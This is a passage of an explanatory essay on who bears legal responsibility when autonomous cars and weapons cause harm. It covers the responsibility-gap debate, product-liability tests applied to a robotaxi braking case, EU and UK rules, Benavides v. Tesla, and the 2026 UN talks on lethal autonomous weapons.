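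Christian List's reply, also from 2021, is more useful to a court. He compared AI systems with organisations, which also aren't human but can pursue goals, make judgments and act on them. On this view, a company can be to blame in its own right. Suppose one team knows that the software has trouble recognising wheelchairs, and another, unaware of this, approves a service outside a hospital. Perhaps neither team did anything terrible, but the company had both facts and could have combined them. A court that looked for one programmer's state of mind, as the Singapore judges did in *Quoine*, would miss the company's failure.

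List also thought that some AI systems might one day meet the conditions for moral responsibility themselves. He suggested that until then, regulators should allow AI systems in high-stakes work only if somebody else has taken on the liability. If a company could transfer its liability to its own software, it would have a reason to do so, because the software has no money to pay damages.

Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would matter. He argued that proponents of the idea had not made clear when such gaps arise, and that neither their worries about the consequences nor Sparrow's premise about just war gave good reason for alarm. Even if there is a gap, an injured person need not go without help, because insurance and strict liability can pay for a broken leg whether or not anybody deserves punishment.

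In a 2016 article, John Danaher described a problem that money may not settle, which he called the retribution gap. People who have suffered a serious wrong often want somebody punished, but the robot is not a fitting target and its makers may not be guilty enough. Danaher worried that the public would then turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also saw the gap as an opportunity for people who want to abandon retribution altogether.

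A court should not lower its standard of guilt because people want someone punished, since that desire does not make anyone deserve punishment. But prosecutors may add to the real risk of scapegoating when they charge only the nearest person, as they did after the Tempe crash. A public inquiry that identifies the decisions that led to a death, or a regulator that revokes a company's permit, could satisfy some of the desire for punishment without treating an engineer as a murderer.

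### One braking failure, three legal tests

Under product law, a split-second act is evidence about a design, so a person injured when a self-driving car fails to brake has to connect that failure to a defect in the car's software.

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph along a lit street at night when a man on a mobility scooter crosses 25 metres ahead. The software takes 1.9 seconds to detect that somebody is riding the scooter, and the car covers about 21 metres in that time. It then brakes at 7 m/s² and hits him at about 19 mph. If it had started braking after 0.3 seconds, as it does for people on foot, it would have stopped in about 12 metres.

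| Test | What the man must prove |
|---|---|
| Risk-utility | A practical alternative design would have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost, and would have prevented or lessened his injury |
| Consumer expectation | The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and this caused his injury |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing or running the car, and this caused his injury |

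Under the risk-utility test, his expert might propose retraining the software on several thousand more recordings of mobility scooters. Suppose this would have cost $3 million and made the cars brake needlessly a little more often, causing another $1 million of damage in rear-end crashes. If the expected number of collisions like this one was six, at an average loss of $1.5 million, retraining would have prevented $9 million in losses at a total cost of $4 million, and the original design looks defective. If the expected number was only two, it would have prevented $3 million in losses, and the company would have a good defence. The case therefore depends on an estimate of how many such collisions to expect, which probably comes from the company's own tests.

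The man must also show that the retrained software would have braked in time for him, which might require a counterfactual replay. The rest of his task is easier in California because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once he shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The consumer expectation test requires much less engineering evidence. The man can play the video and argue that nobody expects a car to drive into a scooter in plain view. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. A company will say that jurors have no everyday experience of machine perception, and it would be right if the dispute were about how the software merged two sensor readings. But jurors know what a car should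 do when somebody is crossing a lit street in front of it, and a complex cause does not make that expectation less reasonable.

The best evidence of negligence would be an email from a tester who had noticed the problem with scooters, or proof that the company had never tested the car around them. If the company had tested carefully and found nothing, the man could lose his negligence claim and still win his design defect claim. Abbott's proposal would often leave him with only a negligence claim based on how the car drove.

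A robotaxi company may have another way to avoid strict liability. Product law applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and a company that keeps its cars and sells rides can argue that it provides a service. It would be odd if the man's rights depended on whether the car that hit him belonged to its manufacturer or to a customer. Courts have extended strict liability to businesses that rent out products, so they have some room to reject the argument.

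### The new European rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write the rules into its own law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical cars sold a week apart may fall under different rules.

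The directive imposes strict liability for defective products. It counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

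The manufacturer's responsibility also continues after the sale. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A European court can therefore largely avoid the question of when a company "sold" software that changes every few weeks, which an American court would have to answer.

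The man on the scooter would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the car was defective. It must also presume a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If he still faces excessive difficulty proving his case because the technology is complex, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

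These rules give a company a strong reason to keep its logs and hand them over. They help less if the logs never recorded the important facts. Judges will also have to protect trade secrets, and a developer will surely claim that its trained software is a trade secret.

In most cases, manufacturers can also avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone, though member states may remove this defence. A company's own ignorance is not enough if the defect could have been discovered. The defence is therefore weak for a system that fails to detect mobility scooters, since any tester could have borrowed one to check.

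The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in other lawsuits over AI, including those against organisations that use a system someone else made. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who wants to sue a police force for using a robot carelessly, rather than sue the robot's manufacturer, must therefore rely on national law.

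### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and the company that designed his car's driver assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with the system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was seriously injured.

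The car had sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash within minutes and then deleted its local copy. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had for years told police and the families' lawyers that it did not have the key data. An expert working for the families recovered the record from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its own copy. The company said it had made mistakes but had not deliberately hidden anything. The families used the data to argue that the system had detected the parked car and a person but had neither braked nor warned McGee.

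On 1 August 2025 the jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the families, and 33% on Tesla. It set the families' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

The families argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them watching the road, and had failed to warn them properly. Tesla's managers had made those decisions over several years, so the families did not have to show what a reasonable machine would have done in the last second. The verdict also fits the conditions for blaming a supervisor, since McGee had chosen to look for his phone while the car was moving.

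Tesla's best argument is about causation. McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla said no car of that time would have prevented the crash. This is a strong answer to the complaint that Autopilot failed to brake, but a weaker one to the claim that the car should have sounded an alarm or refused to run Autopilot on that road.

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, declined to overturn the verdict. A further challenge goes to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. If the verdict survives there, it will support similar claims about driver assistance, but it will not bind other juries. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, so the verdict does not settle how to divide fault when there is no driver.

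### Naming a company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids much of this argument by requiring a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, to accept responsibility before a car goes on the road. This company may be the carmaker or the software developer, but it must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the car driving safely and legally.

If the car does something that would be a traffic offence for a human driver, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to put things right, or suspend its authorisation. Nobody has to decide whether the software was "careless". The Act reserves criminal punishment mainly for dishonesty about safety. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false information, and the penalties rise if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers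 can be guilty too. These offences address conduct like Cruise's omissions after the San Francisco crash.

A 2018 law handles compensation separately. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to win a dispute about training data before being paid. That dispute would be between the insurer and, for example, the manufacturer, which can both afford experts. The government still has to finish many of the detailed rules, so nobody yet knows how well the arrangement will work.

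In the United States, who is legally responsible depends largely on state law. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, which allowed a school district in Austin to cite Waymo. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permit.

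Two Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors rely on their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about how the systems work. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it when the session ends on 3 January 2027.

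The AI LEAD Act would remove doubt about whether software is a product, but a victim would still have to prove a defect. The RISE Act would protect developers on the assumption that a trained person has time to check the machine's advice. That protection may be fair to the maker of a diagnostic tool, but it would make little sense for a system that acts before anyone can check it.

### State responsibility and war torts

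With weapons, the state is the obvious organisation to hold responsible. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Additional Protocol I makes a warring state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may have to pay compensation. It cannot escape responsibility by blaming the programmer or the weapon, because its own forces chose to use the weapon.

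A breach by the state is hard to prove. If a state's drone attacks an ambulance by mistake, the law treats the attack as the state's own act. But the law of war forbids directing attacks at civilians, and the state may reply that nobody directed one at them. If its officers had tested the drone properly and taken every feasible precaution, many lawyers would say that the state broke no rule, as they would if a soldier had made an honest and reasonable mistake.

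Victims may get nothing even when a state has clearly broken international law. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its authority. In 2012 the court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Iran sued the United States at the court over flight 655, but the two governments settled before the judges decided whether the United States had broken the law.

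In a 2016 article, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed filling this gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a war crime. In her view, the state should then have to pay for the serious violation its weapon had caused. People who deserved punishment would still be tried for war crimes.

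Making states pay only for mistakes by autonomous weapons could push them towards weapons that kill more civilians. Suppose an autonomous drone would kill two bystanders by mistake and old artillery would kill ten. If the state must pay for the drone's mistakes but not the gunners', it has a financial reason to use the artillery. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed a broader scheme under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war. This avoids the problem because states would pay whatever weapon they used.

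The broader scheme costs far more, so states are less likely to agree to it. It could also reward an army that hides its fighters among civilians, because its enemy would have to pay for the civilians it killed. And a rich country might come to treat the payments as a fee for killing people. Criminal law would still apply to deliberate killing, but the payments might make commanders less troubled by accidents.

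States have accepted something similar once. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But falling satellites are rare and seldom kill anyone, so governments that expect to fight wars have much more to lose by making the same promise about weapons.

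### What the UN talks produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, said some countries wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. Russia and the United States thought existing law was enough (Al-Monitor, 2026).

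The accountability section of the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states would have to ensure individual accountability by keeping the weapons within a chain of human command. They would also need "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that might have broken the law of war. Internal mechanisms leave armed forces to investigate themselves, as the US Navy did after flight 655.

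A later draft, from July 2026, also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability would let investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a particular target. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep these provisions. Mexico's delegate called them a basis for accountability, according to a United Nations transcript of the September session.

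Some governments objected that these terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war. On 3 September, In den Bosch kept the paragraph but added an explanation of what the terms required. He also cut another paragraph near the end to its essentials, to avoid interfering in countries' "internal matters". Both changes appear in another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

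The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In den Bosch later said that the report included measures on responsibility and accountability, but his summary did not mention traceability by name. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Their remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

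The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this combination may change from one attack to the next. A sensor might find the target, a program elsewhere confirm it and a third machine fire. An investigator would then need records from all three, perhaps from different units. A rule that required only the launcher to keep a log would leave the decision unrecorded.

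The text also has limited legal force. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the group adopted the text that it created no new legal obligations and should not require states to share source code or training data. Governments have understandable reasons to keep them secret. But an outside expert may be unable to rerun an attack without the software, and would then have to rely on the army's own account.

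The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked such an agreement, although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead.

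The expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Any state that wants accountability could already order its forces to preserve the sensor data, the software and the operator's instructions from every attack by an autonomous weapon, and let someone outside the chain of command examine this material when civilians die.
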